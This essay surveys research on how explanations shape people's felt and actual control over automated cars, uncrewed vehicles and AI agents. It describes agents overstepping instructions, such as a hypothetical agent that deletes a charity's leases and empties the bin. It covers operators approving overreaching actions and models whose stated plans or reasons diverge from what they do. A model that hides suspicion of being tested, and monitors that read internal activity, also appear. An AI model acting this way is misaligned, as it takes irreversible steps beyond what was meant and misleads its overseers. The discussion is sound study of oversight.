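The paper's title comes from a writer's story about 1950s pancake mix, whose makers supposedly told cooks to add an unnecessary egg so that the pancakes would feel homemade. The evidence comes from interviews after 15 minutes of use, so it can't establish how much control the sliders added. The writers were wrong only about the sliders, and they still had plenty of real control because they chose when to ask for text and could delete or rewrite it.

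Explanations may make operators feel more in control without giving them more control. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Even if operators like an explanation, designers therefore still have to find out whether it helps them control the system.

### When explanations help operators decide

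The best evidence that explanations can increase actual control comes from military research on uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants acted as operators who sent several kinds of vehicle on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, which differed in how much the agent revealed.

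At each level of transparency, the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. An operator who always followed it would have been right in only five. As transparency increased, performance, trust and perceived usability improved, while workload and response time did not increase. Since the operator decided which plan the vehicles followed, better decisions gave her more control over what they did.

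*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a later study by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, gives this result some support. Greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but letting them choose how much information they saw did not improve their accuracy beyond that of a fixed setting. An adjustable display might still make operators feel more in control, because people tend to feel more agency when they have a choice. Operators' ratings alone could therefore make the adjustment look more useful than it is.

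Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. But "transparency" can refer to a stated goal, a list of reasons or a forecast, and averaging over such different displays could hide a benefit from one of them.

### How a better score can hide more errors

If a system is usually right, an explanation can raise an operator's score just by making her agree more often, so even a clear improvement in performance can be misleading. In the invented example below, an operator judges 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. A persuasive explanation makes any proposal sound sensible, while a revealing one gives her facts she can check.

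| Explanation | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct decisions | Bad proposals let through | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 | 8 | 0.93 |
| Persuasive | 72 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 79 | 13 | 0.90 |
| Revealing | 64 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 81 | 3 | 1.88 |

The two explanations produce nearly the same number of correct decisions, but the operator accepts more than four times as many bad proposals with the persuasive one. Her ability to tell good proposals from bad (d′) is then almost the same as with no explanation. If one bad proposal in ten sends a vehicle into a minefield, the seven extra correct decisions do little to make up for the harm.

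This makes the high error rate in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment an advantage. If only five in eight proposals were good and the operator accepted and rejected them at the same rates as in the table, she would be right 69% of the time with either no explanation or the persuasive one. Simply agreeing more often would not make her right more often, so the improvement Mercado and colleagues found more likely reflects better judgment. That improvement could still have come mainly from accepting good plans, as it did when Tatasciore's students saw how the system had scored each vehicle.

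### Reasons that make wrong advice easier to accept

Research on AI advice has often found that explanations persuade people without improving their decisions. In an influential 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues tested more than 1,500 people. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. It also cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance because people formed general rules about when to trust the AI instead of examining each case.

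A more recent experiment suggests that the same explanation can reduce and increase overreliance at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices online with an AI's help. Some also saw which features had led to each of the AI's answers. The researchers looked separately at people who switched from a correct first judgment to the AI's wrong one and people who switched from a wrong judgment to the AI's correct one.

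Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But they also led people to see the system as more competent and to assign it more responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI was right, so the extra trust did not bring a matching gain from good advice.

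Because the experiment varied only the explanations, the links from trust and responsibility to wrong answers are correlations. People who tended to defer to the AI for some other reason might also have rated it as more responsible. If the proposed mechanism is correct, however, an explanation that works this way could reduce felt control as well as actual control, because someone who hands responsibility to the system presumably feels less in charge of the decision.

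### Two transparency paradoxes

Margondai and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce the feeling of being in charge. They gave 557 business students ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with a recommendation from an AI. One group read only a brief recommendation, while the other also read six to eight bullet points of reasoning. After each scenario, students rated seven statements about their autonomy, including "I would have control over the final outcome", on a scale from 1 to 5.

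Students who had read the detailed reasons reported slightly less autonomy than the other group, averaging 3.73 against 3.84, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that a long list of reasons makes the AI's analysis seem finished, so that the person only has to approve it.

The paper also recommends adapting explanations to users' personalities, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who scored high on openness to experience reported more autonomy with detailed reasons (3.95 against 3.89), but a gap that small could easily be chance, and so could the difference between men and women. The paper says the effect vanished by the ages of 23 to 25 and attributes this to experience, but the effect was as large as ever among the 35 students aged 26 or over.

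The students imagined making decisions that had no consequences, so the experiment didn't measure actual control. It also tested the effect of giving reasons for a single recommendation, not of announcing what a system will do next, so the result doesn't contradict the driving studies in which advance notice helped people feel in control. But it is evidence against the idea that adding reasons to a message always makes people feel more in control.

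Omeiza and colleagues studied a different paradox, in which an honest explanation worries people by exposing the system's mistakes. In their study, 39 people rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car. Each person took several drives, with spoken explanations that were either vague or specific. The specific ones named what the car had detected, so they sometimes revealed errors that the vague ones always hid, such as mistaking a van for a bus.

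The researchers expected vague explanations to make passengers feel safer, but these did no better than specific ones that revealed very few errors. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations exposed the car's mistakes. They had a steering wheel and pedals in front of them but could not take over, so they could not act on this information.

The same information might help an operator who can take over. Omeiza and colleagues say that knowing about a car's imperfections could help a remote operator recognise when to step in. Whether it helps depends largely on the mistake. A car that mistakes a van for a bus will probably still drive correctly, and a driver who takes over because of that mistake may create a danger. But if the car mistakes a child for a traffic cone, the driver needs to know at once. To increase her actual control, the explanation has to help her distinguish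 harmless mistakes from dangerous ones, for instance by reporting an uncertain detection only when it could change what the car does.

### Whether an illusion of control is ever justified

Some researchers see value in the feeling of control even when it is partly false. Nakashima and Kumada propose that maintaining operators' sense of agency during automatic control could keep them involved and so reduce out-of-the-loop problems. As an extreme example of these problems, the review by Wen and colleagues cites reports of Tesla drivers who fell asleep while using Autopilot.

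The sense of agency is also linked to responsibility. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which both the people who gave orders and the people who followed them felt less agency over the resulting actions. An operator who feels that the machine did everything may likewise take no responsibility for what she could have prevented.

An illusion of control can make people accept responsibility that isn't theirs. Blame should depend on what Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, calls the "objective facts of agency", not on how much control someone felt. Suppose a car disconnects the steering wheel during an emergency manoeuvre and hits a cyclist. If a well-timed spoken message made the driver feel that she was steering, she may blame herself and tell the police she was at fault, which would benefit the manufacturer.

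An illusion of control could also delay a driver's response when she has to take over. Suppose the brake pedal does nothing until she switches the driving assistant off. If she knows this, she reaches for the switch first, but if she believes the brake works, she presses it and looks for the switch only after noticing that the car isn't slowing. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 56 metres during a two-second delay.

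Neither the benefit nor this drawback has direct experimental support. The experiments with the dot, the cursor and the circle measured how much control people felt, not how quickly they would notice a failure. The Tokyo drivers' better handovers aren't clear evidence of the benefit, because the position of the wheel could account for them.

The argument from engagement has another weakness. If the operator can intervene, a designer can keep her engaged by showing her what she can really do. If she can't, her attention is of little use until she gets control back. The illusion is therefore easiest to justify when control passes back and forth, but even then a display that shows when she will next be in control could keep her ready without deceiving her. An honest display would also stay effective for longer. The writer who discovered that his sliders did nothing had little reason to trust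 the next slider, and a driver who makes a similar discovery might stop using controls that work.

Designers can create an illusion of control without meaning to. Lighting up a button when someone presses it is ordinary good practice, and the flashing circle worked in much the same way. An honest design would distinguish "brake pressed" from "overtaking cancelled", and show the second message only if the car has cancelled the manoeuvre.

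### When felt and actual control rise together

Research on explanations has mostly measured either actual control or the feeling of it, not both together. Mercado and colleagues recorded how well operators performed, while Margondai and colleagues recorded how autonomous students felt. Researchers have to compare such results to infer when explanations raise both, and those inferences still need a direct test.

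An explanation can improve actual control only if the operator's input can change the outcome when she wants something different from the system. Otherwise it can only raise her feeling of control or leave it unchanged. People in the dot and cursor experiments had the same goal as the software, so they had no chance to find out how little influence they had left. A designer therefore can't treat such smooth cooperation as evidence that the controls work.

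The explanation also has to contain something the operator can check against what she knows. In the uncrewed-vehicle missions, the agent was wrong because of factors its reasoning left out, such as the commander's intent. An operator who could see what the agent had considered could presumably notice more easily what was missing. Similarly, "Overtaking, lane behind clear" gives a driver a fact to check in her mirror, while "Overtaking is the most efficient option" only gives her a reason to agree.

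Checking must also be worth the effort. Margondai and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people sensibly ignore an explanation when reading it takes more effort than catching an error is worth. If the driver needs four seconds to read why the lane is clear and one second to look in the mirror, she should skip the explanation. A message showing her where to look could make the check easier.

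A driver has to be able to see what her own input did, separately from how well the trip went. She learns little about her influence from a smooth arrival, because the software or luck may have produced it. She would learn more if she saw a motorcycle in the mirror, braked, and read "Overtaking cancelled" as the car stayed in its lane. She would then feel more in control because she had just changed what the car did. Where she cannot cancel overtaking, the display should show this before the manoeuvre starts, even though she will probably feel less in control.

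## Instructing AI agents: explaining plans, assumptions and consequences

A driver who brakes and reads "Overtaking cancelled" sees at once what her input did. Someone who instructs an AI agent often can't, because the agent does most of the work after she has given the instruction. Suppose the manager of a charity tells an agent to "clear out old files from the shared drive". The agent treats a file as old if nobody has edited it for two years, finds 412 of them, deletes them and empties the bin. The deleted files include the leases on the charity's shops, which nobody has edited since signing them.

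None of this would have happened without the manager's instruction, but she didn't decide what "old" meant and never saw the list of files. An explanation could have given her the chance to save the leases. Whether she would have taken it may depend on whether she saw the deletion as her own action.

### Giving orders to people and robots

Research on this began with people who give orders to other people. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, had pairs take turns as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key when she chose, a tone sounded up to 600 milliseconds later, and the follower pressed a second key on hearing it. In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders judged the gap before the tone and the gap before the follower's key press to be shorter than followers did. By the measure of intentional binding, leaders felt some agency over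 another person's action.

In the second experiment, the follower's key press set off its own tone. The 23 people in the analysis again judged the gap before the follower's action to be shorter when they were leading (a difference of 0.55 standard deviations). For the gap between that action and its tone, the difference was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. The leader's sense of agency apparently extended to the follower's action but not to its effect. Pfister and colleagues suggest that leaders knew the follower had caused the last tone, or that too much time and too many events separated the tone from the leader's own action. Both explanations would apply to the charity's manager, whose agent may work for an hour after she gives the instruction.

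Pfister's leaders could choose when to act but not what would happen. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), commanders could choose whether another participant received a painful electric shock. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed. One key also gave the victim the shock, which earned money for whoever had decided on it. In some trials the executor decided while the commander watched, and in others the commander told the executor what to do.

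The 35 women in the analysis estimated the gap between key press and tone at 437 milliseconds when they made the choice and pressed the key themselves. They estimated 477 milliseconds when they ordered someone else to press it, almost the same as when they only watched (475). Yet they rated their responsibility as commanders at 81.5% on average, not reliably lower than the 89% they reported when they chose and acted themselves. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly.

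In a second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key and estimated the gap between their own key press and the tone. Their estimates did not differ reliably between the three conditions, but their ratings of responsibility did:

| What happened to the commander's order | Commander's rated responsibility |
|---|---|
| The executor had to carry it out | 90% |
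| A computer replaced it with an order picked at random | 64% |
| The executor could ignore it | 42% |

Commanders had evidently thought about what happened to their orders, but they judged their influence poorly. When the computer picked the order, the commander's choice had no effect on whether the victim received a shock. Commanders still felt more responsible in that case than when the executor was free to disobey, although executors disobeyed on only 32% of trials. Having another person who could decide seems to have lowered commanders' responsibility ratings more than having no influence did.

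People may feel more responsible when a machine carries out their orders than when a person does. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 people gave orders either to a person or to a robot that didn't look human. Binding was the same in both cases, but participants rated their responsibility at 86% with the robot and 76% with the person. However, the robot only pressed the button it was told to press. An AI agent that decides which files are old makes choices its operator didn't, as a human executor might, so the operator may feel less responsible for the result than these participants did.

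### Giving orders to a computer

Johanna Didion, Diego Garaialde and David Coyle replaced Pfister's human follower with a computer in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In their first online experiment, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in half of the trials, and in the rest they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

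The 35 people in the analysis showed binding between their key press and the beep, but no reliable binding between the beep and the voice. They judged the gap between the voice and the square's movement to be longer than expected. Choosing the direction made no difference to any of these results.

The task was artificial, because a beep came between the command and the computer's response, and nothing depended on where the square went. The second experiment removed the beep and replaced the square with a game character that won or lost ten points by moving left or right. This time the 47 people in the analysis did show binding between their key press and the voice. They estimated the gap between the two to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than its length would predict. Their estimates of the gap between the voice and the character's movement were about 31 milliseconds longer than predicted,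 but this difference was not reliable. People thus seem to have felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the outcome.

Their considered judgements were different. The researchers also asked participants to rate from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's latest move. Most ratings were high when participants had chosen the direction and won points, and most were low when the computer had chosen, whether the character won or lost points.

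The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about judgements. Before the analysis, Didion and colleagues removed the effect of each gap's length from the estimates. The remaining scores average roughly zero over all the gaps, so if one gap's score is below zero, another's will tend to be above it. If binding measures agency here, the result therefore shows that people felt more agency over the voice than over the movement, but not that they felt none over the movement. The team reports a similar pattern in the uncorrected estimates. Binding may also be a poor measure in this setting, since Woolford and Suzuki found that it was related to reported agency only when people's partners were human.

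Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge themselves to have caused an outcome when it is meaningful and their command was specific. Their evidence supports the role of specific commands well, but not the role of meaningful outcomes, because they asked for judgements only in the second experiment, where every move was worth points. The judgements were also largely correct, since participants who pressed an arrow key did determine where the character went.

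### From feeling to judgement

Didion and colleagues advise designers not to rely on instinctive feelings of agency if they want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. They recommend that systems encourage people to reflect, if necessary by adding "friction" that slows them down. They did not test any such prompt in their experiments, but they did ask participants, in the rating question, to consider what they had caused. An explanation could prompt operators to consider what they are about to cause, while they can still change the outcome.

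What the operator needs to consider is what her instruction will lead to, including the parts she left open. For the charity's manager, the agent could display three kinds of information before it deletes anything:

| Information | Message | Correction she could make |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find old files, delete them, empty the bin." | "Don't empty the bin." |
| Assumption | "Old means not edited for two years." | "Go by when someone last opened them." |
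| Consequence | "412 files will go, 23 of them opened this month. No backup." | "Show me those 23." |

The plan looks sensible and would probably not make her think of the leases. The assumption might make her think of them if she remembers that some important documents never change. The consequence gives her a specific reason to look, even if she has never thought about how people use the drive.

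If the message were only "You are responsible for this deletion", it would also make her reflect, but she would learn nothing about the files. She might then blame herself for losing the leases without having had a fair chance to save them.

### Correcting assumptions and teaching in advance

If people judge themselves the cause of what they have specified, a system could support that judgement by finding out what they have left unspecified. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a program that does this for images, stories and videos. A user who asks for a picture of a cat's party first sees a diagram of what the picture will contain. Solid borders mark what she asked for, and dashed borders mark what the program has added, such as a patio. She can edit both. Before generating the picture, the program also asks her questions with three to five possible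 answers, and she can press "You Decide" to leave a choice to it.

Eight people from the researchers' institution tried the program for 30 minutes. They rated its effects on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), with 3 meaning unchanged. The averages were 4.1 for sense of agency, 3.9 for control, 3.2 for ownership of the work and 2.8 for authorship. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than the AI tools they normally used. One designer said the questions revealed "the things I didn't think through".

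The study had only eight participants and no control group, so these ratings do little more than justify a proper experiment. Participants compared a new program, which they had just seen demonstrated, with their memories of other tools. The low scores for authorship are still informative, because people who wanted to please the researchers would have had no reason to give them. A list of options can reveal an assumption and still limit what the user considers. One participant had chosen from the program's options at every step and by the end didn't know whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

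The ratings also did not show whether the finished pictures were closer to what people intended. This matters because people can feel more capable with AI without getting better results. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in three countries, who consistently said chatbots increased their agency. One business owner kept using her chatbot after it had promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it.

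Instead of correcting assumptions for each task, an operator could teach the system her preferences once and then let it work alone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much agency they would feel as users of each. These are the ratings that the team's statistical model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5 (the last is calculated from the published coefficients):

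| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, then it works alone | 2.5 |
| It works alone as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional controls it remotely | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act autonomously and still preserve its user's sense of agency if she programs it herself. "Preserve" is too strong, because participants rated their sense of agency with this robot below the middle of the scale, but the rating was much higher than for the manufacturer's autonomous robot. Teaching the robot may not explain the whole difference. In the descriptions, the user could take over the robot she had taught whenever it displeased her, while the manufacturer's robot might start tasks without a command. Participants were also predicting their feelings, since they had only watched a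 video and read about the robots. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, most preferred to control the robot themselves.

Preferences that an operator sets in advance may also protect her less than she expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some wrote policies beforehand about what the agent could do, some approved its actions one by one, and some had an AI model review them. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. The manager could have the same trouble with a rule such as "never delete anything important", because someone still has to decide whether a lease nobody has edited for years is important.

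### Checking a plan before the agent starts

A plan is easier to check than a policy because it concerns one task. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this in a simulation with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers varied whether participants took part in planning and in execution.

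Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which gave them more actual control over the result in those cases. But in some tasks their involvement made the plans worse. It also increased their mental load and made them less confident in their decisions. It didn't help them learn when to trust the agent, which He and colleagues attribute to plans that seemed plausible but were wrong.

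The study measured trust and performance, not felt control, so it doesn't show whether editing a plan makes people feel more in control. The drop in confidence suggests that it may not always. Agents have improved greatly since then, so their plans probably contain fewer mistakes for people to fix, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

The lease example shows that a plan can mislead even when each step follows from the instruction, because the mistake is in a definition that the plan doesn't mention. To find it, the manager would have to see the assumption or the list of files. The agent can't produce that list until it has done some of the work, which is a reason to add a second check partway through the task. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only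 at the end. Their preference isn't evidence that these checks gave them more control, but a check after the agent finds the files and before it deletes them would give the manager the most information available before anything is lost.

### Approving actions one at a time

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. The operator can block the action by refusing. Yet in Yan's experiment, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

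An agent's request for approval often names an action without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

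The other reason is the number of requests. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The reports come from cases where something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage. The two problems make each other worse, since a user has little reason to keep reading requests that she can't understand.

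An agent could give its user more control by asking for approval less often. Suppose it asks her to approve 100 actions in an afternoon, two of them harmful, and she has ten minutes to review them. If each takes 20 seconds to understand, she can review 30 and will catch 0.6 of the two harmful ones on average. If the agent asks only about the ten actions it can't undo, and these include both harmful ones, she can spend a minute on each. The scheme fails if the agent wrongly classes a harmful action as reversible, because it then never asks her about it.

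Experienced users seem to ration their attention in a similar way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for the ones that matter. This would give them more control only if they interrupt at the right moments.

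Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such requests. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what the agents did out of view. Their decisions depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they checked the agent's work varied with how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

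The researchers recommend that requests make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and that systems not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend that systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The charity's agent had permission to delete any file on the drive, so a permissions check would not have flagged the deletion of the leases.

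A refusal can be ambiguous too. If the manager answers "no" when the agent asks to empty the bin, she may object only to that step, or she may have realised that the whole deletion was a mistake. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or the entire approach. If she can only answer "no", the agent might leave the bin full but go on deleting files from the next folder.

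## Producing a true explanation in time for the operator to use it

The charity's manager can correct a plan only if her screen shows the plan the agent will carry out. In the driving experiments, there was seldom any doubt that the car would do what its messages said, because the researchers had scripted both. A designer of a real system has to get the message from the system itself, and how far an operator can rely on it depends on how that system chooses its actions.

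### Reading off a goal

The easiest case is a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a stated goal. The weak cook in the kitchen experiments was a planner, which Le Guillou and colleagues adapted from another group's planning agent for the same game. A planner already stores its current goal and next action, so a designer only has to display them. The message is true when it appears because the same stored values produce both the message and the movement. It can still go out of date if, for example, the participant takes the last onion. The cook then needs a new plan, and the display has to change at the same moment.

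Many learning systems have no such value to display. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it may end up with a rule that maps a camera image directly to a steering angle. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level picks a subgoal, such as being in the left lane, and a lower level learns the movements that achieve it. The designer can then show the subgoal before the movement starts. This works best when people have defined the subgoals in advance. If the system has learned its own, each one may be just a list of numbers, and a label such as "overtake" would be a guess.

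### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Another approach treats the system as a sealed box and works out its intentions from what it does. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes how to do this with a policy graph. Researchers record an agent's behaviour, sort the situations it meets into a limited number of states, and count how often each action and each new state follow. The probability that the agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′ is

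P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the agent's choice and the second is how the world responds. The researchers then propose a desire d, which they define as a particular action in a particular set of states, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's intention towards d is the probability that it will get there from its present state:

I_d(s) = sum of the probabilities of all paths from s that end in the desired action in a desired state

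Suppose a car is behind a lorry with an exit coming up, and records show that in this situation it overtakes 70% of the time and stays behind 30%. If it stays behind, it is always in the correct lane for the exit. If it overtakes, it gets back into that lane soon enough in half of cases. Once in the correct lane, it takes the exit 80% of the time. Its intention to take the exit is then (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.52.

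Montese and colleagues have applied the method to data from real driving. In one example, a self-driving car about to change lanes brakes to a halt when another car cuts into the same space. The method looks up the intentions for that state and produces the explanation that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

An intention of 0.52 is hard to interpret because it mixes how strongly the car's choices favour the exit with how feasible the exit is. To remedy this, Montese is working on the "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. The car behind the lorry could reach 1 by staying there and then taking the exit, so a score of 0.52 means its choices often work against exiting. If traffic were so heavy that even the best choices gave only 0.55, the same score would mean the car was doing nearly all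 it could to exit.

She also wants to explain priorities, for instance that the car put safety ahead of changing lanes. A driver would find that more useful than "avoiding a collision", because they could infer that the car may try the lane change again once the other car has gone.

Speed should not be a problem, because a designer could calculate the values beforehand and have the car look them up. Making the explanations true is harder. The method can attribute only desires that somebody has listed, and it has the least information about rare situations, where the driver most needs help. It also describes habits, so if "stop at the bakery" were a listed intention, a car that stops every morning at a traffic light beside a bakery would score highly on it.

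### Stated plans and stated reasons

Montese doubts that such explanations will stay reliable once agents contain language models. These models can generate fluent explanations themselves, but they do so the same way they generate any other text, and nothing guarantees that an explanation describes what led to the action.

The evidence is most encouraging for explanations of the next action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write each decision on a labelled line before making it. The move contradicted the line in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that in simulated auctions, when a model's plan named an amount, the bid that followed was on average within a dollar of it.

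Wang also shows that a designer could introduce errors by having software extract the decision from the model's free-flowing reasoning. This raised the apparent rate of contradiction to between 22% and 26%, because the reasoning mentioned several moves in passing and the software often picked the wrong one. An operator who skims an agent's running commentary could make the same mistake. The agent may also describe an action before it has settled on one. In the simple grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents' preferences for one action sharpened around a particular point in their reasoning. A message sent before that point gives the operator more notice, but the agent may not do what the message says.

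Longer plans are much less dependable. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three mid-sized models wrote plans and then worked through web, coding and simulated household tasks. They completed the steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. On one set of web tasks, one model followed 62% of its shortest plans and 4% of those with more than ten steps.

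This test is strict, since an agent that sensibly skipped one needless step would fail it. But an operator expecting that step would also have been wrong about what came next. Oota and colleagues had more success with software that enforced the plan, for example by splitting the task into explicit subgoals and giving each to a separate worker. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding tasks. A designer who wants the displayed plan to be true may therefore do better to build a system that has to follow it than to ask the model to report its plan more accurately.

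A model's stated reasons may not match its decision. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In a third of the errors he could interpret, the numbers were reasonable and the rule was right, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one hand, the model put its chance at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". All but one of the 218 errors of this kind were on the cautious side. A reader could have predicted the model's move correctly from its stated decision, but not from its rule. The problem varies between models, and accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

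Researchers disagree about how useful a model's stated reasons are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models may offer coherent but misleading rationales, and that both the answer and the explanation can change when the same question is run again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a more practical test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Explanations improved the observer's accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Using a larger model may not help further, because the paper cites one 2025 study that found explanations became more faithful as models grew and another that found the reverse.

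Prediction is the right test for an operator, but the observers were other language models with effectively no time limit, and two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

### Translating a model's internal activity

If a model's own account is doubtful, one could try to read its activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two more copies of the model. The first turns an activation, a long list of numbers from the middle of the model's computation, into text. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction, and the trained copies recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

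To test whether the text reflected something that affects the model's output, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The text translated from the model's activity suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into numbers, and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

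The method can reveal things a model leaves out of what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. The translations showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. But the translations sometimes invent details, so Anthropic's researchers read them for general themes and look for other evidence. Each activation also takes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to describe. An operator would need about a minute to read a 300-token translation, which covers one instant of the agent's work.

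Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

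For now, these tools suit an auditor better than an operator. An operator might still benefit indirectly from a monitor that compares the agent's announced action with its internal activity and interrupts her only when the two disagree. Such a monitor would need a faster method than generating paragraphs of text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that might be fast enough, since it uses a single linear calculation to identify the concepts a model represents at each layer.

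### What a false message does

In Wegner's experiments, incorrect previews of the helper's movements made people feel no more in control than silence did. False messages can harm actual control more, because an operator who believes one prepares for the wrong event. Suppose a driver reacts one second sooner with a true announcement than with none, and three seconds later with a false one. Announcements then save time on average only if more than three in four are true.

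A driver can quickly detect a false statement about the car's next step. If the car displays "Staying in lane" and pulls out, she knows within seconds that the message was wrong. A false statement about the car's goal can go unnoticed for much longer, because different goals often lead to the same steps. For example, a car might display "Overtaking lorry, to arrive by 17:40" when it is overtaking because the lorry blocks its camera. The driver sees it overtake several lorries, as she expected, and feels she understands it. Then she decides she is in no hurry and sets a later arrival time, but the car still overtakes the next lorry. She felt in control because her predictions had been accurate, but the explanation had misled her about how to change the car's behaviour.

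Designers should therefore take the goal given in an explanation from the process that actually selects the action. If they can't, it would be better for the system to announce its next step without giving a reason.

### How much to show

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, a well-known scheme for choosing what a display shows. It matches what an agent reveals to the three levels of situation awareness: perception, understanding and projection.

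| Level | What the agent reveals | Example for the overtaking car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and planned action | "Overtaking lorry, to arrive by 17:40." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it has considered | "Lorry at 85 km/h. Lane behind clear." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Back in lane 1 km before exit. Rear camera dirty." |

Mercado's experiment with uncrewed vehicles used displays based on these levels. Operators had time to study the plans, and they chose better ones as the agent revealed more. Le Guillou and colleagues consider this model, among others, too demanding. Their objection is reasonable for a driver, because all three messages together would take about ten seconds to speak.

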